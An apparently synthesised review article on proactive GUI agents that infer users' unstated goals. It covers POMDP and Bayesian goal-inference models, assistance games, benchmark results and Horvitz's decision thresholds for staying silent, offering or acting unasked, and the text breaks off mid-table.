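# Proactive and reactive GUI agents: anticipating goals the user has not stated

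## GUI agents and the role of the instruction

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through the graphical user interface, as a person does. It receives screenshots and produces clicks, swipes and typed text. Developers build such agents for phones, web browsers and desktop computers. Most are reactive, meaning they start work only when a user gives an instruction, an explicit request in words. A proactive agent suggests, prepares or does work without an instruction for it. To do this, it must infer a latent goal, which is something the user wants, or would want, but has not stated.

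### How an instructed agent works

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for programmers who want the company's Claude models to operate a desktop, uses the example instruction "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." The programmer's application sends the model this sentence and a list of 17 available actions, including taking a screenshot, clicking, scrolling, typing and waiting. The model operates the computer only by sending requests to the application. If it requests a screenshot, for example, the application captures the screen and returns the image. The model then locates the browser icon in the image and requests a left click at a point 512 pixels across and 742 down, followed by another screenshot. The application performs both actions and returns the new image.

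The next request typically contains three actions: clicking near the top of the browser window, typing "pictures of cats", and taking another screenshot. The application runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because each action depends on the one before. Choosing an image and saving it takes more rounds like this. The loop ends when the model replies in plain text without requesting another action, or when the application reaches its limit on rounds, which is ten in the guide's sample code. The user doesn't need to do anything between giving the opening instruction and receiving the final reply.

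In this loop, the instruction sets the goal and gives the model something to compare each screenshot with when it judges whether the task is finished. Researchers usually formalise the process as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting over time when the true state is only partly visible. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action, takes the current screenshot, the history and the instruction as inputs. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that without the instruction, such a policy cannot determine what state to aim for, and the agent sits idle.

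The best agents now do well when given an instruction. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld, a widely used set of computer tasks, and 75.7% on a stricter version that checks more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals. On the later OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for its GPT-6 Astra model at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. All these scores measure how well an agent follows instructions. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) observes that mobile agents' progress on requested tasks does not show whether a given situation on the screen warrants stepping in at all.

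### The case against waiting

If two friends agree in a chat to have dinner at a certain restaurant on Saturday at seven but neither has booked, a reactive agent on either phone does nothing. A proactive agent with access to the screen could read the conversation and write down a predicted intent, which is a guess at the latent goal phrased as an instruction it could carry out. Here the predicted intent might be "book a table for two on Saturday at 7 pm", and the agent could offer to do so. Chai and colleagues use nearly the same example, and their agent would also offer a reminder and a calendar entry.

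One argument for proactive agents is that giving instructions takes effort. Chai and colleagues argue that current agents often need highly detailed instructions, and that writing them burdens users and interrupts their work. Consistent with this, Anthropic advises programmers to specify well-defined tasks and give explicit instructions for each step. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) add in *Act2Intention* that people are often reluctant to type or speak their intentions at all.

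Users may also forget details before they turn to the agent. If one of the friends no longer remembers the hour or the name of the restaurant, the agent either fails or asks questions. Users can also be unaware of a need. A user who does not know that the restaurant fills up by Thursday will not ask for a booking on Wednesday. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* that an agent which only waits misses chances to help a preoccupied user.

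The arguments from effort and forgetfulness weaken as reactive agents improve, since an agent that can read the chat on request could act on "book the place we just agreed on" and find the name and time itself. The case for anticipation is strongest for needs the user never notices, because better instruction-following doesn't help with those. That case still rests on plausible examples. Chai and colleagues measured how well models guess goals, but not how much effort the guesses would save. Oh and colleagues also note that irrelevant suggestions, badly timed interruptions and poor work take time to review and correct, and that this loss can outweigh the benefit.

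The idea is older than language models. In a 1994 article excerpted in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory complained that the dominant style of computing made users start every task. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated the remedy in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*. Maes described a program that brought up earlier e-mails from the sender of the message on screen, in case the user had forgotten to answer one. Ben Shneiderman argued that people must be able to predict and control their software to take responsibility for what they do with it.

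### Four uses of the word "proactive"

Researchers apply the word to at least four abilities, and they differ in how much the user has already done.

| What the agent anticipates | Has the user given an instruction? | In the restaurant example |
|---|---|---|
| Further help around a request | Yes | The user asks whether the restaurant is good, and the agent also looks for free tables |
| Changes on the screen during a task | Yes | The user says "book it", and the agent catches that the seven o'clock slot has gone before it clicks |
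| The task now under way | No, but the user has begun the task | The user has opened the booking page, and the agent offers to finish the form |
| A goal the user has not begun to pursue | No | The user is still in the chat, and the agent offers to book |

*AppAgent-Pro* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a phone agent that adds help beyond a given instruction. It works in three stages. In the first, the language model GPT-4o judges whether material from apps would improve the answer and writes a sub-task for each promising app. In the paper's main example, the user types "How to keep a cat", and the sub-tasks are to find a beginner's guide on YouTube and to list cat food and grooming tools on Amazon. In the second stage, the agent runs the searches on the phone. A shallow mode searches on the user's main query and ranks the results by page title. A deep mode splits the question into several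 queries, opens the result pages and writes further queries until it judges the material sufficient. The last stage merges the findings, including screenshots, with the model's own written answer.

The system can also answer without using any apps, as it does when a user asks how many hours there are in a day. Zhao and colleagues present three such demonstrations but no measurement of whether people wanted the additional material. Their agent faces an easier problem than the agent in the restaurant chat, because a user who has typed a question has already shown that some help is welcome.

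In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), "proactive perception" is about timing within a task the user has already assigned. An ordinary agent takes a screenshot, reasons, acts, waits a fixed time and repeats. It receives no new image while it reasons. The gap between observing and acting averages 6.51 seconds on OSWorld, long enough for a dialog box to appear and interfere with the planned click. The paper's system, NightWatch, adds a small second model that monitors the screen continuously and answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the page is still loading. Based on the answers, threshold rules cancel reasoning that a change has made obsolete, discard a click whose target has moved, or wake the agent once the screen settles.

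Su and colleagues tested two agents. On 100 desktop tasks, the larger agent's time spent outside its own reasoning fell from 197.4 to 132.7 seconds per task, while success stayed about the same (68.0% against 66.3%). Total time fell by 8%. On 49 web tasks where the page changes by itself, success rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, but that gain is about as large as the spread between repeated runs, and the smaller agent showed no gain. The method cannot help when the screen changes faster than the agent can finish one round of reasoning. The agent pursues only the task that the user set, so the results concern efficiency and provide no evidence about guessing goals.

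Once the user has started a task, a system can recognise it without an instruction. In *FC-MIR* (Yang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), developed at the phone maker vivo, the user switches on a screen recording. The software drops blurred and repeated frames, and a model summarises what the user has been doing and proposes next steps. For someone who has been booking flights, it might offer to find hotels for the same dates. The user picks a suggestion, and a GUI agent carries it out.

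Four experts rated the suggested operations for 30 recordings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the suggestions averaged 0.90 for relevance but 0.59 for usefulness, defined as whether the user would adopt the suggestion. The experts disagreed about usefulness, with individual averages from 0.40 to 0.80, and none of them was the user in question. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to how little the model knew about the person. *GUIDE* (2026) gives models a related test, using recordings of people working in software. The models must identify the user's state and intentions and decide whether and how to help.

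Chai and colleagues distinguish FC-MIR, which they describe as help with a task in progress, from their own aim of inferring future goals, such as proposing a booking before the user has opened any restaurant app. The distinction is less sharp than they suggest, because one of Yang and colleagues' examples is a chat that mentions two restaurants, from which the system should predict what the user will look up next. A clearer difference is who starts the process. A user who switches on a recording has asked for attention, though not for anything in particular. Yan and colleagues separate the steps more clearly. Their agent first turns a series of taps into a description of the current intention, such as ordering an ice-free latte through a delivery app. It then predicts the next intention from earlier ones, the time and a profile of the user, and acts on that prediction only after the user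 confirms it.

The central ability of a proactive agent is predicting a goal that the user has neither stated nor begun to pursue. *ProAgentBench* (2026) similarly defines a proactive agent as a system that continuously monitors the screen and contacts the user when it detects a need. *PersonalAlign* (2026) describes this ability as acting on an empty instruction, meaning that the user's request is left blank in the formula and the agent works from records of past behaviour. In its example, a phone's navigation app has already set the route home when the user leaves the office. The experiments in *PersonalAlign* cover only the prediction of intent, because testing unprompted execution would need a live environment and a simulated user, a program that plays the user and can accept or reject what the agent does.

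According to Oh and colleagues, an agent given an empty instruction must judge whether, what, when and how to act. In the restaurant chat, the friends may intend to walk in without a booking, or one of them may already have phoned. In either case, an agent could complete the booking flawlessly even though nobody wanted it.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose that over a week a user has ten real needs that an agent could meet. The agent makes 20 suggestions, and eight of them match a need. Its precision, the share of suggestions that were right, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of real needs that it caught, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. The other 12 suggestions are false alarms, made when the user had no matching need. Researchers often combine the two rates into a single number, F1, their harmonic mean:

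F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an agent cannot get a high F1 by offering help at every opportunity. But F1 treats the two kinds of error symmetrically. A more cautious agent that makes five suggestions in the same week, four of them right, has a precision of 80% and a recall of 40%, and its F1 is also 0.53. It bothers the user needlessly once instead of 12 times, but it misses six needs instead of two. *ProAgentBench* names both harms, interruption from needless suggestions and a poorer experience from missed needs. Which agent is better depends on the relative size of these harms, which F1 does not measure. F1 also doesn't help with an hour of idle scrolling in which the user needs nothing. Recall is undefined because there are no needs to catch, so a test has to count the false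 alarms separately.

How much trouble a false alarm causes depends on intervention depth, which is how far the agent goes unasked. Oh and colleagues distinguish three levels. An agent can prepare, by gathering material without showing it or changing anything; suggest, by presenting something for the user to review; or execute, by acting without further confirmation. For the two friends, preparing means checking which tables are free on Saturday, suggesting means offering to book one, and executing means making the reservation. If they had meant to cook at home, preparing would waste some computing time, suggesting would give them an offer to read and dismiss, and executing would leave a reservation that somebody has to notice and cancel. The right depth also varies by task for the same person. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a software developer lets an agent edit test code freely but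 insists on reviewing changes to the application itself.

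## Modelling the user's goal as hidden

Whether an agent should book a table for the two friends depends on what they want, which the agent cannot observe. The POMDP, the usual mathematical model of a GUI agent, includes hidden state to represent what the agent cannot observe. When the agent is given an instruction, the instruction supplies the goal, and the hidden state consists of facts about the device and the services behind it. A proactive agent has no instruction, so its hidden state also includes the user's goal.

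### The model of an instructed agent

Suppose a user has told an agent to "book a table for two on Saturday at 7 pm", and the restaurant's booking page is open. The model has five parts, which determine the agent's belief.

| Part | Meaning | On the booking page |
|---|---|---|
| States | The full condition of the device and the services it uses, visible or not | Which tables the restaurant's server still has free |
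| Actions | What the agent can do | Tapping "7 pm" |
| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given the state and the action | The tap usually opens a form, but sometimes the page times out |
| Rewards | A number that scores the outcome | 1 if the right table ends up reserved, otherwise 0 |
| Observations | What the agent receives | A screenshot that shows seven o'clock as free |
| Belief | The probability the agent assigns to each possible state | 95% that the slot really is free |

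Transitions involve chance because devices are unreliable. In an example from *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time and otherwise changes nothing because of a slow network or system error. In theory the agent keeps its belief as explicit probabilities, but agents built on language models rarely do. According to *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), they commonly add every observation and action to a growing history and leave the model to work out the current state from it.

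Chai and colleagues write the policy of an instructed agent as

a_t ~ π(a | s_t, I, H)

The agent draws its action at step t from a probability distribution π, given the current screenshot s_t, the instruction I and the history H of earlier screenshots and actions. A screenshot is an observation, although s normally stands for a state. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of office tasks for desktop agents, distinguishes the two, and Yan and colleagues write o_t for what is on the screen. The difference matters on the booking page, where the screenshot may still show seven o'clock as free after someone else has taken the table. It matters more for a proactive agent, because no screenshot shows what the user wants.

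In the formula, the instruction I selects the reward. The reward in *WindowsWorld* depends on the user's request as well as on what the agent did. The same eight taps, ending in a confirmed reservation, earn 1 if the request was to book a table and 0 if it was to put the dinner in the calendar. Without I there is no reward function, so all actions, including doing nothing, rank equally. Chai and colleagues therefore call the instruction a "strictly necessary prerequisite". That is true of this policy, but an agent could also consider several possible goals, each with its own reward, and weight them by how probable they are.

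### Treating the goal as part of the state

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed this idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, before GUI agents used language models. In their model, the user has picked one goal from a finite set, and the assistant can see everything except which goal it is. The state consists of the visible world and the goal. The user's actions are evidence about the goal, because people with different goals tend to do different things.

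Write x for what is on the screen, g for a possible goal and b(g) for the probability the agent currently gives it. When the user takes an action u, Bayes' rule gives

new b(g) = b(g) × P(u | x, g) / Z

Here P(u | x, g) is the probability that a user with goal g, looking at screen x, takes action u. Z is the sum of b(g) × P(u | x, g) over all goals, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The rule assumes that the goal stays the same while the agent watches, and that the user's next action depends only on the goal and the current screen.

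In the restaurant chat, suppose the agent considers three possibilities, and the user then opens the restaurant's page in a map app. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Possible goal | Belief before | P(opens the map page) | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a table | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 0.69 |
| Calendar entry only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.11 |
| No task for the agent | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.20 |

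The products add up to 0.175, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. A single tap raises the probability that the user wants to book from 20% to 69%, because the tap is 12 times as likely from someone who wants to book as from someone who needs nothing. If the user then opens the calendar, which has probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.05 under the three goals, the belief changes again, to 0.43, 0.50 and 0.06.

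The result also depends heavily on the starting belief. The example begins just after two people have agreed to have dinner, when a booking is fairly plausible. At an ordinary moment of phone use, the agent might start from probabilities of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.95. After the same tap on the map page, the probability would then be 26% for a booking and 68% for no task. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of the field by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), points out that most moments in a stream of screens offer no occasion for help. An agent whose starting belief doesn't reflect this will often infer needs that don't exist.

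Fern and colleagues' assistant estimates the probabilities by observing the user's habits, starting from the assumption that people act roughly sensibly for their goals. The agent in Chai and colleagues' formulation has less information, because it receives only screenshots and has to infer the taps from the differences between them. A language model that reads those screenshots and names a likely intent makes a single guess instead of combining a prior with likelihoods. Tang and colleagues therefore use the POMDP to describe and analyse such systems, without assuming that any of them solves it.

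The hidden state can include more than the user's goal. Tang and colleagues add how urgent the need is, how interruptible the user is at that moment, and which long-term outcomes the user would endorse. They deliberately exclude permission. In their model, an agent may estimate whether the user would let it pay a deposit, but it cannot treat that estimate as consent. Actual permissions are stored in a separate record, which changes only when the user verifiably grants or withdraws one.

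Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, also treat the user's goal as hidden, in their case for household robots. Their reactive robot chooses its actions from the goal, the user's way of working, the current state and the history, while their "unprompted" robot has only the state and the history. Patel and Chernova distinguish inferring a goal the user is already pursuing from anticipating one the user has not yet begun. A robot that only infers can help with the coffee once someone reaches for a cup, but to anticipate the coffee at eight in the morning, it needs to know the person's routine. In the Bayesian update, that knowledge enters through the starting belief, before the person has done anything that reveals the goal.

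### Instructions are evidence too

The agent can update its belief after an instruction with the same rule it uses for a tap, because an instruction is also a user action that is far more likely under some goals than others. Suppose that, after the map page, the user says "Book us a table for two at seven". If a person who wants a booking is 200 times as likely to say this as a person with either of the other goals, the probability that the user wants a booking rises to 99.8%. The agent can then act as though it knew the goal, which is what the instructed policy assumes.

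Now suppose the user says "Sort out Saturday" instead. Someone who wants a booking and someone who wants a calendar entry might be equally likely to say this, and someone who needs nothing 200 times less likely. The belief becomes 86% booking, 14% calendar entry and 0.1% no task. The agent no longer has to infer whether help is welcome, but it still has to infer which task the user means, because the request didn't change the relative probability of the two.

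Reactive and proactive agents therefore differ in degree in this model. Tang and colleagues' definition reflects this by allowing the current instruction to be complete, underspecified or empty. They count an intervention as proactive if the system introduces something the instruction did not entail, such as a subgoal, a moment to act or a question, and could have stayed silent or done something else. A reminder that the user set for six o'clock is not proactive by this definition, even though the phone starts the interaction, because the user chose the time. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) similarly treats each message to a chatbot as a partial observation of what the user wants, but it lets that intent change from turn to turn, whereas Fern and colleagues' basic model keeps it fixed within an episode.

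*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests how well language models fill in what an instruction leaves out. In its motivating example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the current account, which triggers overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned if a sequence of actions could achieve it without achieving everything the person wanted.

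The experiment used 500 automatically generated planning puzzles in five domains, such as stacking blocks or scheduling satellites. Each goal consisted of two to six facts to be made true, and the researchers withheld some of these from the model. The model saw the plan the person expected it to follow, which held clues to the withheld facts. Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of the models that completed most of the puzzles, found between 44% and 75% of the withheld facts, depending on the domain. It found all of them, without adding wrong ones, in only 15% to 56% of the puzzles. None of the models asked a question unless prompted to. When the researchers prompted them to ask questions and had another language model answer for the person, performance improved greatly in some domains.

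These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better. The researchers also chose the withheld facts at random, whereas real omissions follow patterns that a model could exploit if it knew, for example, how people usually pay rent. Even so, the task was easier than a proactive agent's in one respect, because the model always knew that the person wanted something and was given part of the goal in writing.

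### Fixed users, teaching users and users who can refuse

When the goal is hidden, a model of assistance must also describe how the user behaves. Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment. Their hidden-goal MDP (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the agent sees the full state) consists of the world states, the possible goals, the actions of user and assistant, the transitions, the rewards, the starting probabilities and the user's fixed policy. User and assistant take turns, and the assistant can pass. The assistant aims to maximise the expected total reward from the user's point of view, and the reward can include a penalty for each action.

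Fern and colleagues proved that making the goal the only hidden thing does not make the worst case any easier. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. The proof relies on an unusual kind of user, whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Simple strategies can work well when a user's first few actions reveal the goal.

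Fern and colleagues use a narrower model to show how well an assistant can help when the user's goal is hidden. For every action the user might take, the assistant has a matching "helper action", such as opening the door the user is about to walk through. The user accepts the help if it suits the goal and otherwise carries on. The assistant rules out every goal that conflicts with what the user has done, then offers the help most likely to suit the user's goal, given those that remain. Each wrong offer at least halves the total prior probability of the remaining goals. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant can make at most ten wrong offers before only one goal remains.

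The guarantee depends on the assumption that a wrong offer doesn't burden the user. This is reasonable for a door that opens needlessly, and Fern and colleagues extend it to a desktop assistant that offers shortcuts to the folder it expects the user to open. They specify that they mean physical burden. The model omits the burden of a suggestion that covers part of the screen or interrupts a thought, so ten wrong offers on a phone could be enough for the user to switch the agent off.

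Later work in the same tradition reintroduces some costs. In *NOPA* (2023), a helper in a simulated home maximises the probability that the user's goal is satisfied minus the cost of its own action. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of acting on an uncertain belief about the goal. One picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. The other draws one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and pursues it. Averaging is safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would put another likely goal out of reach, because it keeps both reachable. But in a case where the belief was wrong, averaging failed, while the random method sometimes helped by luck.

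A user whose behaviour is fixed has no reason to make the assistant's job easier. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the user a reason by modelling them as a second player. In this setup, now called an assistance game, the human and the robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the human can gain by acting in a way that informs the robot. The paper identifies this incentive to teach as the main difference from Fern and colleagues' model.

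Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if alone would infer from this that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average if every value was equally likely beforehand. It would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, the robot infers that the two are worth about the same and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as if the robot were absent is not always the person's best choice.

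They also show that the two-player game reduces to a POMDP for a single decision-maker, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about the reward. The POMDP is still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human act perfectly rationally. Even so, most experiments before 2025 involved at most about ten possible goals.

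Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, raised the number of possible goals to more than 10^400. Their assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. A standard reinforcement learning method failed: most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning, which the standard method tried to learn together. A neural network predicts the rewards and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

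With a simulated player, the assistant cut the player's building actions from 200 to 158, while the completed share of the house rose from 71% to 80%. In a study with real players, it also significantly reduced their actions, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it had built walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the others. These results show that an assistant can act usefully on a belief over a vast number of goals. However, a phone agent must also consider that the user may have no task at all, which was the most probable case at the start of the restaurant example. The Minecraft assistant never had to consider this because every player in the experiment wanted a house.

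Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (PARE), model phone use more directly, as a Stackelberg POMDP. The name comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a market in which one firm moves first and another responds. On each turn the user acts first, for example by opening an e-mail. The agent sees the action and can look up information in any app, propose a plan or wait. The user can accept or reject a proposed plan, and the agent carries it out only if the user accepts. The agent earns 1 for each accepted plan, loses 1 for each rejected one and gets nothing for waiting. It earns a further reward at the end if the user's goals have been met.

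In PARE, a test environment where a language model plays the user, the instruction goes to this simulated user instead of the agent. The instruction might be to put a meeting with Alice on the calendar after an e-mail about it arrives. The agent gets only a general description of its role as a helper. When a new e-mail arrives, a notification shows the user the sender and subject, while the agent receives the full text. A user who has not yet read the message may therefore turn down a plan that serves their goal. Acceptance in PARE means that the user believes the plan will help, so a rejection is imperfect evidence about what the user wants.

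Nathani and colleagues suggest using acceptance as a reward for training agents, but Tang and colleagues warn against this. An agent that makes a poor suggestion can learn from the rejection, but one that stays silent never finds out whether the user needed help. Training on the visible responses favours moments when people readily say yes, and can neglect people who would benefit more. PARE's second reward partly addresses this problem, because an agent doesn't receive it if it stays silent while a goal goes unmet. That reward requires knowing the user's goals, which is possible in a simulation but rarely on a real phone.

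### Intent recommendation as prediction

Chai and colleagues give a proactive agent a simpler objective than any of these models. From a trajectory of screenshots T and a user profile P, the agent should find the set of intents with the highest probability:

best set of intents = arg max P(intents | T, P)

"Arg max" means the most probable set of intents. Each intent is phrased as an instruction, and the most probable set can be empty. The profile serves as a starting belief about what the user wants. Given the same series of property listings, Chai and colleagues expect the agent to suggest that a wealthy user buy an expensive home and that a student rent a cheap one.

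| Model | What the agent cannot see | The user's part | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal MDP | The goal | Follows a fixed policy | Expected reward, which can include action costs |
| Assistance game | What the shared reward depends on | Acts, and can teach | Expected shared reward |
| Stackelberg POMDP | The user's goals | Acts first, then accepts or rejects plans | Plans accepted and goals met |
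| Intent recommendation | The user's future intents | Supplies screenshots and a profile | Probability that the prediction is right |

The last objective leaves out the agent's possible actions, how bad their consequences could be, and the user's response. It returns "book a table" whether the probability is 0.69 or 0.99, and whether the agent is about to show a small card or pay a deposit. To decide what to do with a prediction, the agent needs to know how probable it is and how bad a mistake would be. The prediction step in Yan and colleagues' agent has the same limit. The proactive part of that agent ends when the user confirms a prediction. The prediction then replaces the instruction I, and an ordinary instructed policy carries it out. PARE's agent works the same way after the user accepts a plan.

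Predicting and helping also have different measures of success. Chai and colleagues want the agent to find intents that the user is likely to "execute or desire next", but a user may desire something without going on to do it. An offer to book the friends' table saves perhaps a minute if one of them is about to book it anyway, but it saves the dinner if both would have forgotten until Friday and found the restaurant full. A correct prediction scores the same in both cases. Patel and Chernova instead add up the value of the goals achieved with a robot's help, subtract the effort spent, and compare the result with that of the same person acting alone, so a robot that predicts correctly but gets in the way can score below zero.

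Patel and Chernova tested earlier household-robot methods that had looked good on fixed records of human behaviour. With a simulated person who adapted to what the robot did, performance collapsed, and some methods created more work than they saved. The simulated person was a language model, and undoing a physical mistake in a kitchen takes more effort than dismissing a suggestion on a screen. But the cause also applies to GUI agents. Once an agent has offered to book a table, what the user does next is partly a reaction to the offer, and a recording made without the agent cannot include that reaction.

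### When several goals fit the same behaviour

All these models assume that behaviour carries enough information about goals, and an old objection is that it often does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in general, many reward functions are consistent with the same observed behaviour, and that earlier methods used a rule of thumb to pick one. In the restaurant example, someone who wants to book and someone who plans to walk in would both look up the address. If both are equally likely to open the map page, observing that tap does not change the relative probabilities of the two goals.

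Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out how far this can limit an assistant. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At a certain point, the first shape needs the next block at the side. For the second, the side and the top are equally good. If the person places a block at the side, the probability of that action was 1 under the first shape and 1/2 under the second. A robot that gave the first shape a probability b now gives it

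2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, so the robot still rates the second shape as more likely and builds it. Placing the block on top would have been worse, since that action fits only the second shape. Whenever b starts below one third, the person has no move that stops the robot from building the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. It remains even if the robot assumes the person never makes a mistake, because a correct action for one goal is also correct for the other.

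Human error makes the user's goal harder to infer. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats both the user's goals and the user's biases as unknown. A user who has not booked by Wednesday may not want to, or may want to but keep putting it off. The two users have behaved the same way so far, but the first needs nothing from the agent and the second might welcome a prompt.

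The objection is most serious for needs that users have not noticed, which are also the needs most worth anticipating. Someone who doesn't know that the restaurant fills up by Thursday behaves on Wednesday as if it never fills up. P(u | x, g) is then the same with and without the need, so watching the user doesn't change the agent's belief. The agent has to rely instead on knowledge of the restaurant or of what similar people have wanted. Such a user resembles the uninformative user in Fern and colleagues' proof, but is common in real life.

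Lazarski and Fisac themselves reply that people can signal their goals. Suppose the person expects the robot to read each action literally and picks the one that will steer it best. If the robot then reads that action as a deliberate signal, two actions that are equally good for the task can have different meanings. They prove that, in a class of games that includes the block example, one such round of reasoning reveals the goal in a single step. Critics worry that the robot would over-interpret the actions of users who are not signalling. Lazarski and Fisac answer that a robot that reads actions as signals is still easier to steer, whatever the user intended.

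That answer suits a person building something with a robot, but it is weaker for a phone agent that works in the background. To send a signal, users have to remember that the agent is watching and know how it will interpret a tap, so they might as well type a request. Corrections like the broken block in AssistanceZero need less forethought, but they come only after the agent has made a mistake.

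Another reply is that the agent can often help without knowing which goal is right. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that you need to know very little about the finished house to dig its foundation, but a lot to decorate it. Checking which tables are free on Saturday is useful if the friends want to book and harmless if they don't, so the agent can do it whether it thinks the chance that they want to book is 69% or only 26%. Making the reservation is right only if they do want to book.

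The agent can also wait for more evidence or ask the user. Fern and colleagues expect that in many settings a few more of the user's actions will make the goal clear. Patel and Chernova reply that when there are many possible goals, the agent may become confident about one only after the chance to help has passed. Asking can identify the goal sooner, and it is the only one of these methods that can reveal a need the user had not considered. For example, the agent might mention that the restaurant fills up early and ask whether to book. But the agent must already have a reason to ask about that restaurant, and each question takes some of the user's attention.

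## Deciding whether to speak, act or stay silent

An agent that estimates a 69% chance that the user wants a booking still has to choose whether to stay silent, offer to book or book without asking. Lee (2026), in *Proactive Computing*, calls this step the "prediction-to-action gap" and argues that an accurate prediction doesn't by itself justify an intervention. In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research published a rule that weighs the probability that the user has a goal against the benefit or harm of each option, and later systems still build on it.

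### Horvitz's rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz looked for a middle position in the debate between Shneiderman and Maes. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start a task. His example was LookOut, a program that read each e-mail the user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit.

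Write p for the probability that the user has the goal, and u for the value of an outcome to the user. The expected values of acting and staying silent are

EV(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

EV(silent) = p × u(silent, goal) + (1 − p) × u(silent, no goal)

The agent should choose the option with the higher expected value. Both are straight lines in p, and setting them equal gives the probability at which they cross:

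p* = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + gain from acting rightly)

Acting wrongly loses u(silent, no goal) − u(act, no goal), and acting rightly gains u(act, goal) − u(silent, goal). Acting is better when the probability of the goal is above p*. Asking the user adds a third expected-utility line. Horvitz observes that an unwanted question typically does less harm than an unwanted action, while a welcome question helps less than doing the job immediately. Asking is then best at intermediate probabilities, with one threshold between silence and asking and a higher one between asking and acting.

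The following values for the restaurant example are invented for illustration. An offer to book plays the part of Horvitz's question.

| Option | Value if the user wants a booking | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer to book | +2 | −1 | 3p − 1 |
| Book unasked | +3 | −10 | 13p − 10 |

Offering beats silence when 3p − 1 > 0, which means p > 1/3. Booking beats offering when 13p − 10 > 3p − 1, which means p > 0.9. Booking also beats silence once p is above about 0.77, but offering is better still until p reaches 0.9.

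The restaurant chat left the agent's belief at 69%. At that level, an offer is worth 1.07 and an unasked booking is worth −1.03, so the agent should offer. The same tap at an ordinary moment left the belief at 26%, and the agent should stay silent. "Sort out Saturday" left it at 86%, and the agent should still only offer. An explicit request to book raised it to 99.8%, which is high enough for the agent to make the booking.

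The upper threshold is the confidence above which asking for confirmation is no longer worthwhile. Suppose that reading and answering an offer reduces the user's utility by 1, whatever the answer. A correct offer leads to a booking worth 3, for a net gain of 2, and a wrong one gives a net loss of 1. Asking for confirmation therefore loses 1 every time but avoids a loss of 10 whenever the guess is wrong, so it is worthwhile as long as the agent would be wrong more than one time in ten.

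If the penalty for an unwanted offer were 7 instead of 1, offering would never be the best choice, and the agent should switch directly from silence to booking when p reaches 77%. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that, when the value of every option is a straight line in p, the best choice can change only where two lines cross, and some options may never be best. They also caution that asking, assisting and acting don't form a natural scale from timid to bold.

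Horvitz describes three circumstances that move the thresholds. The numbers below are again invented, and each row changes one value from the first table.

| Circumstance | Changed value | Offer when p is above |
|---|---|---|
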